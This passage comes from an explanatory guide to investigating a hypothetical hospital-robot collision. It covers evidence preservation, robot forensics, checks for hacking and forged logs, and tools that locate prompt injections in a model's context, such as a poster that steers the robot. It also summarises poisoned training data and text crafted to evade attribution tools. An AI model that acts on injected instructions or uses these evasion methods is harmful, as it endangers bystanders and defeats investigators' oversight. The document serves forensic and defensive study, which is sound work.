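On the same day, investigators should ask the robot's maker, the cloud host and the model provider to preserve their records. Each request should give the robot's serial number, the account, the time and time zone, and the identifiers of the model requests made around 14:03:22. The provider may hold the model's inputs, replies and hidden instructions, its traffic with outside tools, and its exact version. The maker may hold uploads from the robot, update records and remote logins, and the cloud host may have access logs and old storage snapshots. Investigators should also request a list of everything each company received from the robot that day, because it may include files they did not know existed.

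Some records expire quickly. OpenAI's compliance platform for business customers keeps logs for 30 days, and OpenAI warns that deleted data cannot be recovered. Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, August 26 2026* (2026) describes a new guide for investigators that explains what OpenAI's services log, what a customer must switch on before an incident and how soon the data expire. Guides to Claude, Gemini and Copilot are due to follow.

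Other records may never have existed. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve user data. According to the blogger Willison, the company said the order did not affect customers who reach its models through their own software under a "Zero Data Retention" agreement. A hospital might choose such an agreement to protect its patients' privacy. The only copy of the context may then be on the hospital's own server, and neither a letter nor a later court order could obtain another from the provider.

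### Who can reach which evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access by what investigators can obtain, not by whom they work for. White-box access covers the model's internals and training data, which usually only its developer has. Grey-box access covers the deployment, including logs, standing instructions, retrieved documents and tool records. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and timing. Access in real cases is often mixed. For example, an investigator may have the logs but not the standing instructions.

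In the paper's invented example, a financial assistant promotes a fraudulent product, and three investigators reach different conclusions. The model's provider links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm that used the assistant shows, with medium confidence, that a suspicious entry in its reference store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The regulator can show a harmful pattern but not its cause, and learns that the provider has since updated the model. The confidence levels are only illustrative.

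In the hospital case, the operator has grey-box access and the provider has white-box access. The visitor's expert starts with less than black-box access, because the visitor saw only the robot's movement, not the model's inputs. Police can get grey-box access by seizing the robot and the server.

According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the evidence closest to the act, such as the model's context, is lost unless someone was already saving it. The evidence that lasts often explains the cause best, but the provider usually holds it, and the people first affected by an incident may find it the hardest to obtain.

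How much this matters depends on the claim. An operator who blames a backdoor may need the provider's weights and training data. If the operator blames the poster instead, the best evidence is the context on the hospital's own server, which the visitor cannot access. The visitor's lawyers should therefore send a preservation request to the hospital as well as to the companies.

### What examiners have recovered from robots and AI agents

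Zenbo is a household robot from the Taiwanese company Asus that runs on Android, the phone software. For *Forensic Investigation of Humanoid Social Robot* (2024), Iqbal, Kazim and colleagues reset a Zenbo to its factory state, copied its files, used it for two weeks and copied them again. They chose which files to examine by checking which hashes had changed. They copied the files over a USB cable without overriding the robot's access restrictions, and they did not examine deleted files or working memory.

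The data recovered from Zenbo included users' names and photographs, dated lists of calls, calendar entries, system logs, and the import date and full script of each added app. Zenbo had also saved its own spoken replies in daily files that did not record the time of each reply. The recovered data did not include users' voice commands, network addresses, or anything connecting an added app to the phone it came from. If the hospital robot kept similar records, an investigator might learn that it announced a left turn but not what anyone had said to it beforehand.

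The first copy also kept Iqbal and colleagues from misreading text files full of voice commands. They initially took the files for a record of what users had said, but the same files were present after a factory reset. Some folders also showed the time they were copied instead of the time they were created. An examiner in the hospital case should therefore borrow an unused robot of the same model for comparison. *Security Awareness and Forensic Investigation of Junior Zenbo Robot* (Hilal, Hilal and Hilal, 2024) reports attacks carried out on the same model through open ports and weak Wi-Fi security, and guides examiners to the main traces.

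Janarthanan and Zargari studied ROS bags, the files in which the robot software ROS records data. They drove a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, around a virtual house and recorded its movements and camera images with ROS 1, the older version of the software. ROS's own tools could play the recording back. With Autopsy, a general forensic program, they identified the file's format version and some header fields but did not decode the recorded messages. They concluded that investigators need specialised tools.

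The paper also appears to misread the header values. It reports 16 data chunks and 15 connections, but these figures are almost certainly field lengths. The format stores each field's length just before the field. The label "chunk_count=" and its four-byte value take up 16 bytes, and "conn_count=" and its value take up 15. Those lengths would be the same in every bag of that version, whatever the robot had recorded. An opposing expert could use such an error to challenge a court report. Examiners can avoid it by opening a copy of the bag with ROS's own tools. They should also repair an unfinished recording only on a copy, because the ROS 1 repair tool rewrites the file.

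*A digital forensic framework for investigating Robot Operating System (ROS) environments* (Abeykoon, Li and Hussein, 2025) proposes ROSFF, a procedure for collecting evidence from all of a robot's ROS programs instead of a single disk. Its four phases are collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Abeykoon's doctoral thesis, *Development of digital investigation framework for Robot Operating System (ROS)*, adds automatic detection of unusual activity and storage that prevents later changes, and reports more comprehensive results than existing frameworks. The monitoring has to be running before the incident, so police can use only the procedure on a robot without it. Like a ROS bag, ROSFF would probably miss the hospital robot's context.

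Some commercial robots store a lot of data even without a dedicated recorder. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes a robotic lawn mower, the Hookii Neomow, that held more than 8.4 GB of logs, maps, camera images and core dumps, which are copies of a program's memory saved when it crashes. A core dump may preserve a little working memory even after the robot loses power. The mower also uploaded files to its maker automatically, so an investigator might find copies there.

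Gruber and Hilgert's study of OpenClaw gives a better idea of what traces a language model's actions leave, although OpenClaw is a software assistant, not a robot. They ran it on a virtual Linux computer, saved the disk after each task and compared successive copies. The session transcripts contained the user's messages, each tool call with its result, and any reasoning the model's provider had returned, which for some leading models was only a summary. Deleting a session only renamed its transcript. But OpenClaw did not store the complete context it sent to the model, so someone investigating a suspected prompt injection would have to reconstruct it from the transcript and other files.

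The study also shows why nobody should restart such a system after an incident. OpenClaw deletes logs more than a day old when it starts up, so a restart two days after the incident could erase the entries that matter. It also stores its logs in a folder for temporary files, which many Linux computers empty at every restart.

Identical requests could leave different traces. When asked for a reminder, the assistant sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file, so a missing scheduled job does not prove that nobody asked for a reminder. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine working memory or network traffic, and they tested only one operating system.

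### Custody of things that keep changing

The chain of custody for the poster lists who took it down, who has held the envelope and who has opened it. A robot's memory is harder to document because it may change after the collision, before investigators copy it.

Suppose the hospital's twenty robots share a store of notes about the building. At 14:20 another robot passes the poster and adds a note, and at 14:41 a porter deletes an entry about the pharmacy. If an investigator exports the store at 15:12, the copy will be genuine but will include both changes, so it won't match the store as it was at 14:03. The custody record should give the time of the export, the name of the person who made it, the hash of the copy and every known change since 14:03.

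Investigators can sometimes use such a copy to recover earlier versions of files. Gruber and Hilgert could do this with OpenClaw because its transcripts record what the assistant writes to its files, but the transcripts don't include changes that a person made directly. In the hospital, a similar transcript would show the second robot's note but not the porter's deletion. To find the deletion, the investigator would need the store's version history or a backup. Retrieved documents need the same care, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise freezing the whole store together with the logs and settings. They regard custody of changing AI evidence as an unsolved problem, and nobody has yet evaluated their workflow on a set of real investigations.

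Outsiders cannot copy a cloud model. They can save the inputs and replies, along with their times and the version name the provider reported, and ask the provider to keep that version available. Without model-version attestation, they have to trust the provider that the model they test is the one the robot used. Tests should start early, in case the provider retires the version, and run from a separate account so that they add nothing to the robot's memory.

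### When the manufacturer makes the first extraction

In April 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo in Key Largo, Florida. The car sent a file about the collision to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion, according to *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui. The file showed what the car's cameras had detected.

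The police investigator trusted Tesla to help him. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), a fiercely critical account from a trade website, quotes his testimony that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need to make a formal demand and dictated what his letter should say. Tesla's reply did not include the collision file.

Two months after the crash, the investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician later swore he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that contradicted it. Alan Moore, an expert for the victims' side, testified that switching on the computer started automatic processes, possibly including a software update, on the storage that held the file.

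In 2024 the victims' lawyers got the computers back from the police. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained, but a hacker advising the lawyers objected strongly. He worked from a complete copy of the storage and within minutes found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the file. Electrek reports that the copy also showed the file's hash and its location on Tesla's server, and that Tesla then produced the original.

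Tesla said it had been clumsy but had hidden nothing. The judge found insufficient evidence that the failure was intentional, but ordered the company to pay the cost of recovering the data. A jury held Tesla 33% liable and awarded $243 million. The case is on appeal, and three state attorneys general have asked the court to overturn or reduce the award (凤凰网科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026).

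The maker of the hospital robot may also have something to lose, but its engineers may be the only people who know how to read the robot's storage. They can still help if an independent examiner first makes a complete copy and they work on a duplicate while experts for the other parties watch.

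## Checking whether someone took over the software, the network or the sensors

Once examiners have copies of the robot's storage and memory, they should look for a takeover before they look for an injected instruction. Takeover is conventional hacking, and examiners have decades of practice in finding most of its traces on ordinary computers. An intruder can also falsify the other records, including the saved context, so investigators who start with the context might spend weeks trying to explain an instruction that the robot's model never received.

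Published flaws show that robots can be hacked. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), attackers could exploit 167 of its 255 robot-specific flaws over a network, with no login and no action by the user. Only 127 of the 255 had a confirmed fix. To find out whether someone did take over the hospital robot, examiners must check its files, logins, commands, memory and network traffic.

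### Comparing the files with the maker's versions

The examiner hashes every file on a copy of the robot's storage and compares the hashes with the maker's list for the same version. Any file that differs from the list or is missing from it needs an explanation. The comparison should cover the AI model and its add-on files, each program's startup settings, and the safety limits. OT Security Notes' *OT Forensics* (2026), teaching notes on industrial control systems, also advises looking for hidden routines and conditional triggers.

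A change to the safety limits could explain why the hospital robot failed to stop, but not why it turned left. *CAI* (2025) demonstrates an AI agent that examines a MiR-100, a wheeled transport robot. In the robot's ROS system, the agent found evidence that an attacker had disabled the protective stop zones, the areas where an obstacle should make the robot stop.

A changed file proves that the robot was not running the maker's version. It doesn't show who made the change, and a hospital technician may have made it for a good reason. The examiner still has to work out what the change does and whether it was in place by 14:03.

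If every file matches the list, and the list came directly from the maker, the stored software was probably not altered. The robot's acceptance of an update is much weaker evidence that its software is genuine. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the American government's database of software flaws, warns that outsiders can alter Unitree's updates and that its robots may still accept them. The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree offered in February 2026, although nobody had then published a way to install such an update without the owner's knowledge. Even if every file matches, a malicious program may have run only in memory, or an intruder may have used a valid password without changing anything.

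### A UR3 hacked on purpose

In most investigations, examiners never learn for certain whether they were right. In *Forensic Investigation of A Hacked Industrial Robot*, Gong, Chow and colleagues (2020) hacked the robot themselves, a Universal Robots UR3 arm designed for industrial work beside people. They attacked it over the network and through physical access, then made a forensic copy of its data and analysed it in detail. Because they knew what they had done, they could judge what the traces did and did not reveal. An expert in the hospital case could do the same with a spare robot.

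Other research on the same arm suggests where to look. IOActive (2017) combined six flaws to remotely change the safety limits of Universal Robots arms and disable their emergency buttons. *Security Analysis of Software Updates for Industrial Robots* (Chan, Chow and Tang) examines the UR3's software updates, which earlier studies of robots had not covered. Updates replace a robot's software, so an examiner should check where each one in the arm's history came from. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* reports a more recent flaw, now patched, that let anyone who could reach one network service on the controller take it over without logging in, so login records might look normal after such an attack.

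### Logins, pairings and updates

The next step is to list every login, Bluetooth pairing, update and restart before the collision, with all times in one time zone. *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (2018) adds the connection and disconnection of physical parts, and odd values from individual components. If someone had fitted a device between the hospital robot's camera and its computer, the log might show that the camera disconnected for four minutes on Sunday night.

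An unknown account that logged in at 13:50 and changed the navigation settings would be strong evidence of a takeover. A login under the nurse's name would be weaker evidence, because the nurse may have logged in as usual. A correct key does not identify who used it if many robots share that key. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that all units of Unitree's G1 humanoid shared one built-in encryption key. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) states that Boston Dynamics gives each Spot its own keys, so a valid key would leave investigators with fewer suspects on a Spot than on a G1.

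A list with nothing unusual in it is useful only if the alleged attack needed a login or a pairing. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, that lets a modified app join a live session unnoticed, alongside the real operator. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, knew of no fix. The robot's log might show only one legitimate session even though two people were steering.

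### Following a wheel command back to its sender

The examiner then traces the command that turned the wheels back to the ROS message that carried it, the program that sent the message, the model's plan and the context. In the hospital, the command at 14:03:22 should lead back to the plan at 14:03:21. If the examiner finds no plan, someone may have forged the command. But the recorder may also have dropped an entry, or a technician may have been driving the robot with a handheld controller, so the examiner should check both possibilities before blaming an intruder.

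If every command can be traced to a plan, a forged command from outside is unlikely, but the sender's identity may still be false. The older ROS 1 does not authenticate the programs that register with it, so a hostile program can use a trusted name. Modern Robotics & A.I. also describes how a certificate taken from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to send commands to other people's vacuums until the maker fixed the problem in July 2026. The examiner should therefore also check that what each command did matches what the plan required. A command to turn left is suspicious if the plan was to go straight on, whichever program sent it.

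### Searching the memory for unknown or disconnected programs

Some intrusions leave no trace in storage. *Volatile memory forensics for the Robot Operating System* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) showed how a copy of a robot's working memory can reveal one. In ROS 1, a central program called the master keeps a list of the robot's programs and helps senders and receivers find each other. Anyone on the robot's internal network can remove a program from the list without a password.

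They simulated a robot with two main programs, a "talker" that sent messages and a "listener" that received them. They copied the memory before and after using an attack tool to remove the talker from the ROS master's list. The talker was still running, but the master would have notified the listener that it was no longer available. On a real robot, the program cut off in this way might be the one that reports obstacles.

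To detect the attack, they wrote an add-on for Volatility, software that analyses copies of memory. The add-on finds every program that uses ROS and examines its network connections. If a program is still listening for new connections on a port where the other side has already closed one, the add-on marks it as probably unregistered. In the second copy, it marked only the talker. A standard Volatility function recovered the commands typed on the machine, including the one that launched the attack tool at 18:09:46, four seconds before the command to make the second copy.

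The result is less conclusive than it looks. The command was in the robot's memory because the researchers had typed it on the same machine. An intruder using a separate laptop would leave it in that laptop's memory instead. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues also warn that they had validated their detection rule only in a simple scenario, and a crashed receiver might leave a similar half-closed connection. The rule doesn't carry over directly to ROS 2, which has no master. Later methods, such as the ROSFF procedure in *A digital forensic framework*, use evidence beyond one machine's memory.

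An unknown program in the hospital robot's memory would be a strong lead, and the examiner could analyse what it was able to do. If the examiner finds none, that is evidence mainly about the moment the memory was copied. A program that closed itself at 14:05 may be missing from a copy made at 14:40, and some hostile software hides from analysis tools.

### Comparing the hospital's network records with the cloud's

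The cloud provider's records are useful because an intruder on the hospital's server cannot edit them. Suppose the robot made one decision every two seconds during a half-hour trip. The hospital's gateway should have logged 900 requests to the model. If the provider counted 914, someone may have used the hospital's account from elsewhere, though automatic retries can also produce extra entries. If the provider's copy of the reply at 14:03:21 was "continue straight" and the server's copy was "turn left", someone or something changed the reply after it left the provider.

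The robot's maker may hold another useful copy of the robot's data. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* reports that the G1, for example, regularly uploads data to outside servers, including sound, images, location and motor data. An intruder who later edited the robot's files could not change the data already uploaded. However, traffic to an unfamiliar foreign server is normal for such a robot, so it is not a sign of intrusion.

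If the two sets of records agree, probably nobody altered the messages between the hospital and the cloud. But neither set would include a Bluetooth connection made from the corridor.

### What a takeover of a Unitree G1 would leave behind

The Unitree G1 has had serious Bluetooth flaws twice. IEEE RAS reported in September 2025 that one infected Unitree robot could find and infect others nearby. On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more flaws in the G1 EDU, the version for research and teaching. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes them as separate routes to root access (complete control of the computer), one from the robot's network and the other from Bluetooth range. Laflamme used the network flaw to help demonstrate the Bluetooth attack.

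*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an intruder could replace the onboard AI models of a robot weighing about 90 pounds (41 kg), alter how it perceives and moves, and disable its collision detection. An examiner could use the published descriptions to decide where to look for traces.

| Place | Possible trace | Why it might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree's cloud | A request for the robot's key from an account that did not own it | Unitree may not have kept the record |
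| Robot's storage | An added file, changed Wi-Fi settings | The intruder could delete or restore them |
| Robot's memory | An unknown program, a service that restarted | Someone switched the robot off |
| Building's Wi-Fi logs | The robot leaves the network before the act | The robot was not using the building's Wi-Fi |
| Bluetooth pairing list | None | The attack needs no pairing |

The building's Wi-Fi logs are promising because the demonstrated attack made the robot join a hotspot the attacker controlled, and an intruder on the robot could not edit those logs. Robots also lose their connection for ordinary reasons, so a gap in the logs at the right time would need support from other evidence. Examiners should also check any other G1 that was nearby, since one robot could pass the attack to another, though Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room.

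Fixes exist, but nobody has fully confirmed that they work. In July 2026 Unitree's cloud began checking that an account owned the robot before releasing its key, which stopped the demonstrated attack from working. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists software up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable to the Bluetooth attack. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks that attack, although Laflamme has not checked. If a G1 injured someone today, its software version would therefore be one of the first things investigators should establish. They should also ask Unitree who requested the robot's key before July, because The Hacker News points out that someone who already had the key would not need the cloud to release it.

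### Genuine messages with false contents

A robot's log can give a false account even when every message in it has a valid signature. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, demonstrated this on a Franka robot arm running ROS 2 with its security features switched on. Their hostile software altered messages just before ROS 2 signed and encrypted them. The arm made unauthorised movements while the operator's screen showed it picking up and placing an object as usual. The attack worked in all 200 runs, 100 with the security features on and 100 with them off.

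The attack left the official ROS 2 files unchanged and needed no administrator rights. An examiner who compared only those files with the maker's versions would have found nothing wrong, so the comparison should also cover added files and start-up settings. The hostile software could arrive in a ready-made package from a third party. Shen and colleagues found that such packages from outside the main publishers made up about 10% of 74.7 million ROS-related downloads, though they do not suggest that these packages are malicious.

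They also tested whether software could recognise the false data.

| Detector looks for | Crude forgeries that passed | Refined forgeries that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Values outside the arm's normal range | 97% | 98% |
| Speeds that do not fit the changes in position | 11% | 100% |
| Joints that do not tremble together as real ones do | 5% | 95% |
| Patterns over time that differ from real hardware | 13% | 87% |

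The crude forgeries came straight from a simulator. For the refined ones, the researchers added realistic vibration and friction and calculated position, speed and force from the same simulated motion. If the four detectors missed forgeries independently, about 81% of the refined ones would pass all four (0.98 × 1.00 × 0.95 × 0.87). These tests can expose a careless forger, but a log that passes them may still be false. The paper gives no false-alarm rates, so it is hard to say how much an alarm would prove.

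Shen and colleagues propose that a protected chip at the sensor should sign each new reading immediately, together with a running number. Software that handles the reading later could then neither forge nor replay it. Someone could still cause a false reading by aiming a laser at the distance sensor, and the chip would sign it.

Their experiment assumes that no independent, trusted sensor is watching the robot. A hospital corridor may have several other sources of evidence, such as a security camera or the memory of a separate motor controller. These sources are independent only if the intruder could not have changed them all from one place. A wheel count that passed through the compromised ROS computer, for example, would not be independent evidence.

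### One inconsistency in the hospital case

Suppose the ROS log gives the robot's speed just before the collision as 0.5 metres per second. The expert compares this with two other records of the last second before impact.

| Record | Measurement | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| ROS log | Reported speed | 0.5 m/s |
| Motor controller's own memory | 2.4 wheel turns of 0.63 m each | 1.5 m/s |
| Corridor security camera | Five floor tiles of 30 cm each | 1.5 m/s |

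The motor controller also recorded a jump in electric current as the robot pushed against the visitor, while the current in the ROS log stayed level. The camera rules out the possibility that the wheels spun on a wet floor, which would have made the wheel count too high.

The visitor's injuries provide a rougher check on the robot's speed. The energy of a moving robot is half its mass times the square of its speed. At 60 kilograms, the hospital robot would carry 7.5 joules at the logged speed and 67.5 joules at the measured one, nine times as much. Sabouri calculates 225 joules for a 50-kilogram robot at three metres per second and considers that enough to injure someone severely. Deep bruising at the height of the bumper would fit the higher speed better. A broken wrist would be weak evidence of speed, because even a gentle push can cause a fall that breaks a wrist.

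The ROS log is therefore wrong. A hacker may have falsified the speed, or an engineer may have entered the wrong wheel size, which would make the log understate the speed on every trip. The expert can check for a wheel-size error by comparing the previous day's log with that day's security footage. If the log was accurate until 14:02:40 and wrong from then on, falsified data become much more likely. If the hashes that the insurer received still match the log, nobody rewrote it afterwards, so the false speed was already there when the recorder saved it.

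A poster could have caused this only if the model had tools that could alter the robot's software. The finding would support a claim of takeover, but it would also weaken the evidence that the poster was there, because the camera pictures that reached the model after 14:02:40 may have passed through the same compromised software. Investigators would need another record of the wall before they could trust a picture of the poster in the model's context.

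### When finding no intrusion is evidence of none

Investigators of physical crimes often rely on Locard's exchange principle, which holds that contact between objects always leaves a trace. CyBOK's *Forensics v1.0.1*, part of a reference work on cybersecurity, cautions that lasting digital traces are not inevitable. The value of a clean search depends on how likely it was to find the alleged intrusion. If the search never raises a false alarm, the calculation is simple:

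odds of a takeover after a clean search = odds before × (1 − chance that the search would have found it)

Suppose the chance of a takeover, based on the other evidence, is one in three. Finding no traces lowers that chance to about 5% if the search would have found nine in ten takeovers of the alleged kind, but only to about 29% if it would have found two in ten. Examiners can estimate the detection rate by repeating the alleged attack on an identical robot and searching for its traces, much as Gong and colleagues did with the UR3.

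Investigators can rule out a compromise only if the operator alleges a specific route of attack. No search can exclude the claim that somebody hacked the robot somehow, but that claim is weaker when experts can explain the events without an intruder, as in *R v F*.

Suppose the operator says that someone in the corridor took over the robot by Bluetooth, using an attack like the one on the G1. That claim would be hard to believe if the hospital's Wi-Fi logs show the robot connected without a break until 14:04, its files match the maker's versions, and a specialist copied its memory before anyone restarted it and found no sign of an intruder. But if the only logs were on the robot and a porter restarted it at 14:10, finding no trace of an attack would prove almost nothing, because an intruder could have deleted the logs and the restart would have erased the memory.

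## Finding an injected instruction in what the model was given

If the files, logins and commands show no sign of a takeover, the examiner can trust the saved context more and search it for an injected instruction. The context for one decision by the hospital robot may run to 8,000 tokens, or about a dozen pages, plus a picture.

### Dividing the context by source

The examiner first splits the context by who could have written each part. For the decision that sent the robot into the visitor, the result might look like this.

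| Part of the context | Who could write it | Contents at 14:03:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The operator's administrators | "Obey safety signs and staff notices" |
| Order | Anyone with the nurse's account | "Take samples to the laboratory" |
| Camera picture | Anyone in the corridor | Blank wall, pharmacy door, one person |
| Retrieved text | Whoever maintains the map | "Laboratory: straight on" |
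| Tool replies | The navigation software | "Path clear" |
| Notes for the trip | The model, or an intruder on the server | "Left at pharmacy, per sign" |

The left turn appears only in the note. To find its origin, the examiner searches every earlier record for the same words. The plan at 14:03:21 also contains them, but it came after the note and can't be their source. Suppose the note first appears at 13:57:41, one second after the robot photographed the poster by the lifts. The examiner then divides up the context for 13:57:40 in the same way and finds the poster in the camera picture. If the note instead first appeared while the robot was charging, with no picture or model output that could have produced it, somebody probably typed it into the memory. The search can fail if the model paraphrased the poster, so the examiner should also read the notes and pictures in order.

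### Text that reads as an instruction

Software can help when there is too much text to read. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's internal state differs measurably when a text contains an instruction. They planted instructions in half of 20,000 texts and ran all of them through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They then trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups using the model's state at the last token. In tests on other texts, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of the clean ones and missed 1.4% of the contaminated ones. None of eight rival detectors did nearly as well on both measures, and one of them, DataSentinel, flagged every clean document in two collections of long texts.

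A hospital corridor would be a harder test, because it is full of legitimate instructions, such as "keep left" and "no entry". If the robot made a decision every two seconds, even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about 108 false alarms in a 12-hour day, so it makes sense to run a detector only on the contexts leading up to the turn.

PIShield only reports that a text contains an instruction somewhere. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, built software that marks the planted words. It works in three steps:

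1. It cuts each sentence wherever two neighbouring words differ sharply in meaning.
2. It finds the earliest piece at which a detector, retrained on fragments, classes the text so far as contaminated. It removes that piece and repeats the search until the detector passes what is left.
3. It checks the pieces that follow each planted command, because detectors react to commands and often miss the material that goes with them. It marks pieces that make the rest of the text less probable, as foreign material tends to do.

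Testing pieces together matters because an attacker can spread an instruction over several places. For each of 30 products, Jia and colleagues split an instruction across three of the product's ten reviews. When they ran the retrained detector on each review separately, it missed 32% of the contaminated reviews in one attack and 64% in another. Their full method missed 2% and 4%, and wrongly flagged no more than 1% of the clean reviews. An instruction spread over three hospital signs would pose a similar problem.

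PromptLocate needs the contaminated text but no access to the model that read it, so even the visitor's expert could use it after obtaining the context. Jia and colleagues also tested it on an agent running GPT-4o in four simulated settings, including a bank and an office. PromptLocate found 73% to 96% of the planted words, and 86% to 98% of the words it marked were planted.

The method depends on the injected text containing a command. A false notice reading "The laboratory is now on the left after the pharmacy" could redirect the robot without ordering it to do anything. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limited effect against misinformation of this kind.

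Neither tool examines what the model did next. A hit therefore shows that the words reached the model, but not that they changed its plan. Models often ignore injected instructions, as Qwen did with most of the notes in the robot-arm trials by Samarakoon and colleagues. A prosecutor could accept that the poster was in the model's context and still argue that the robot turned left to avoid a trolley.

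### Passages that the output depended on

Other methods start from the output and work backwards to the passages behind it. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, measure how much each part of the context raises the probability of the output the model actually gave. They feed the parts to the model one at a time, in random order, and score each addition:

score = P(output | parts already added + this part) − P(output | parts already added)

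Suppose the model has a 5% chance of producing "turn left" from the map and the order alone, and a 90% chance once it also has the note. The note scores 0.85 in this ordering, where it comes after the map and the order. Averaging its scores over many orderings gives the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit. TracLLM averages only the highest fifth of the scores, because a part may matter only once another is present. It combines this measure with two simpler ones, one that tests each part alone and one that removes each part in turn.

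Scoring every passage of a long text this way would take too long, so TracLLM scores groups of passages. It keeps the five best groups, splits each in half, and repeats until each group holds one passage. With 200 passages, this takes six rounds of at most ten groups each.

The random orderings help expose instructions that work only in combination. For example, one sign might say that "Code Lilac" means turn left at the pharmacy, and another that Code Lilac is in force. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, planting pairs of texts that depended on each other in a similar way. TracLLM found 95% of the malicious passages, while testing each passage alone found 14%.

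*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method from a team with the same lead author. It ranks passages by attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when writing a new one, which controls how much the earlier token contributes. Averaging attention over a whole passage works poorly because most of the words carry little useful signal, so AttnTrace averages only the five tokens with the most attention. Several malicious passages with the same aim also divide the attention between them, so AttnTrace repeats the measurement on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages, so that fewer of them share the attention at once.

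The table gives the main results for finding planted instructions. Precision is the share of the text a tool flagged that was malicious, and recall is the share of the malicious text that the tool flagged.

| Tool | Access it needs | Precision | Recall | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLocate | None to the model that made the decision | 95–100% | 95–100% | About 11 seconds |
| TracLLM | Repeated runs of the model, preferably with its probabilities | 94–98% | 77–84% | 6 to 11 minutes |
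| AttnTrace | The model's internal weights, or an open model as a stand-in | 96–99% | 78–85% | 19 to 44 seconds |

PromptLocate's figures are not directly comparable with the others because they come from much shorter texts, in 49 combinations of intended and injected tasks. TracLLM and AttnTrace used stories, meeting transcripts and encyclopedia articles averaging between 10,600 and 18,400 words, with an instruction planted five times in each. Llama 3.1 8B produced the outputs. When AttnTrace tested PromptLocate on one of these collections, about 93% of the tokens PromptLocate marked were not part of an injected instruction.

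Both ranking tools returned five passages in these tests, regardless of how many were malicious. This suited tests with five planted instructions but would suit the hospital case less well. When the TracLLM team planted only one instruction, the tool found 93% of the malicious passages, but only 24% of the passages it returned were malicious. It would also return five passages from a context that nobody had tampered with. An examiner who reported the list without explaining this could make an ordinary line of the map look like an attack.

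Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds the responsible passages under certain conditions. One is that the model never gives the same output without those passages. Robots may not meet this condition. In the Santa Cruz experiment, for example, InternVL sometimes chose to drive on even when there was no sign.

If the robot's model runs in the cloud, limited access to it is likely to be the main obstacle. When the model's probabilities aren't available, TracLLM can compare the wording of the model's replies instead. AttnTrace can run an open model in place of the closed one. Using Llama 3.1 8B in place of GPT-5, it found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's answers. This is a good way to find suspect passages, but it shows which passages were important in Llama's processing of GPT-5's answer, not what happened inside GPT-5.

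Attackers may also try to hide from these tools. AttnTrace tested this by using an optimisation program to write malicious text that would mislead the model while attracting little of its attention. The tool still ranked that text first in every successful attack, because text that attracted little attention also tended to lose its effect.

### Finding the program call that let it in

An examiner who has found a malicious passage still needs to know how it entered the system. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-Researcher, an AI research assistant, gave a user false information in a report on Nvidia's share price. Its log pointed to a poisoned document in its knowledge base but did not record which program call had loaded it. The source code contained 1,895 calls that might have brought in outside material. An analyst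 matched log messages to the code and ruled out the parts that could not have been involved, but this still left 1,518 calls to check, which meant hours of reading.

Their tool, Origin, maps where the data returned by each call can travel through the program. It then sorts the program's functions by what they do, such as receiving requests, retrieving stored material or assembling the model's prompt. An analyst can query it, for instance, for every route by which stored documents reach the prompt and then affect an action. In eight attacks on five applications, two to four such queries left only the correct candidate each time. Three existing code-analysis tools confirmed the correct call's route in only one of 24 attempts, even though Cai and colleagues gave them the call in advance.

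One of the eight attacks resembles the hospital robot's note. An attacker sent a chat message to the assistant Quivr, which saved the message in its memory and retrieved it later in a conversation with somebody else. The analyst traced the saving and the retrieval separately, then connected them through the database table that both used.

Origin needs the source code, and the developer must label 2% to 9% of the functions. It covers only applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents whose model decides what to do next, because the code alone does not show which tool such an agent used. This rules out many robots with planners like Gemini Robotics ER 2, which choose among tools as they go. A simpler delivery robot, whose program always takes a picture, assembles the context, calls the model and drives, might qualify. Even then, Origin would identify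 only the call that loaded the note. The examiner would need a log of the call's inputs to find out which file it had opened.

### A correct guess is not a finding

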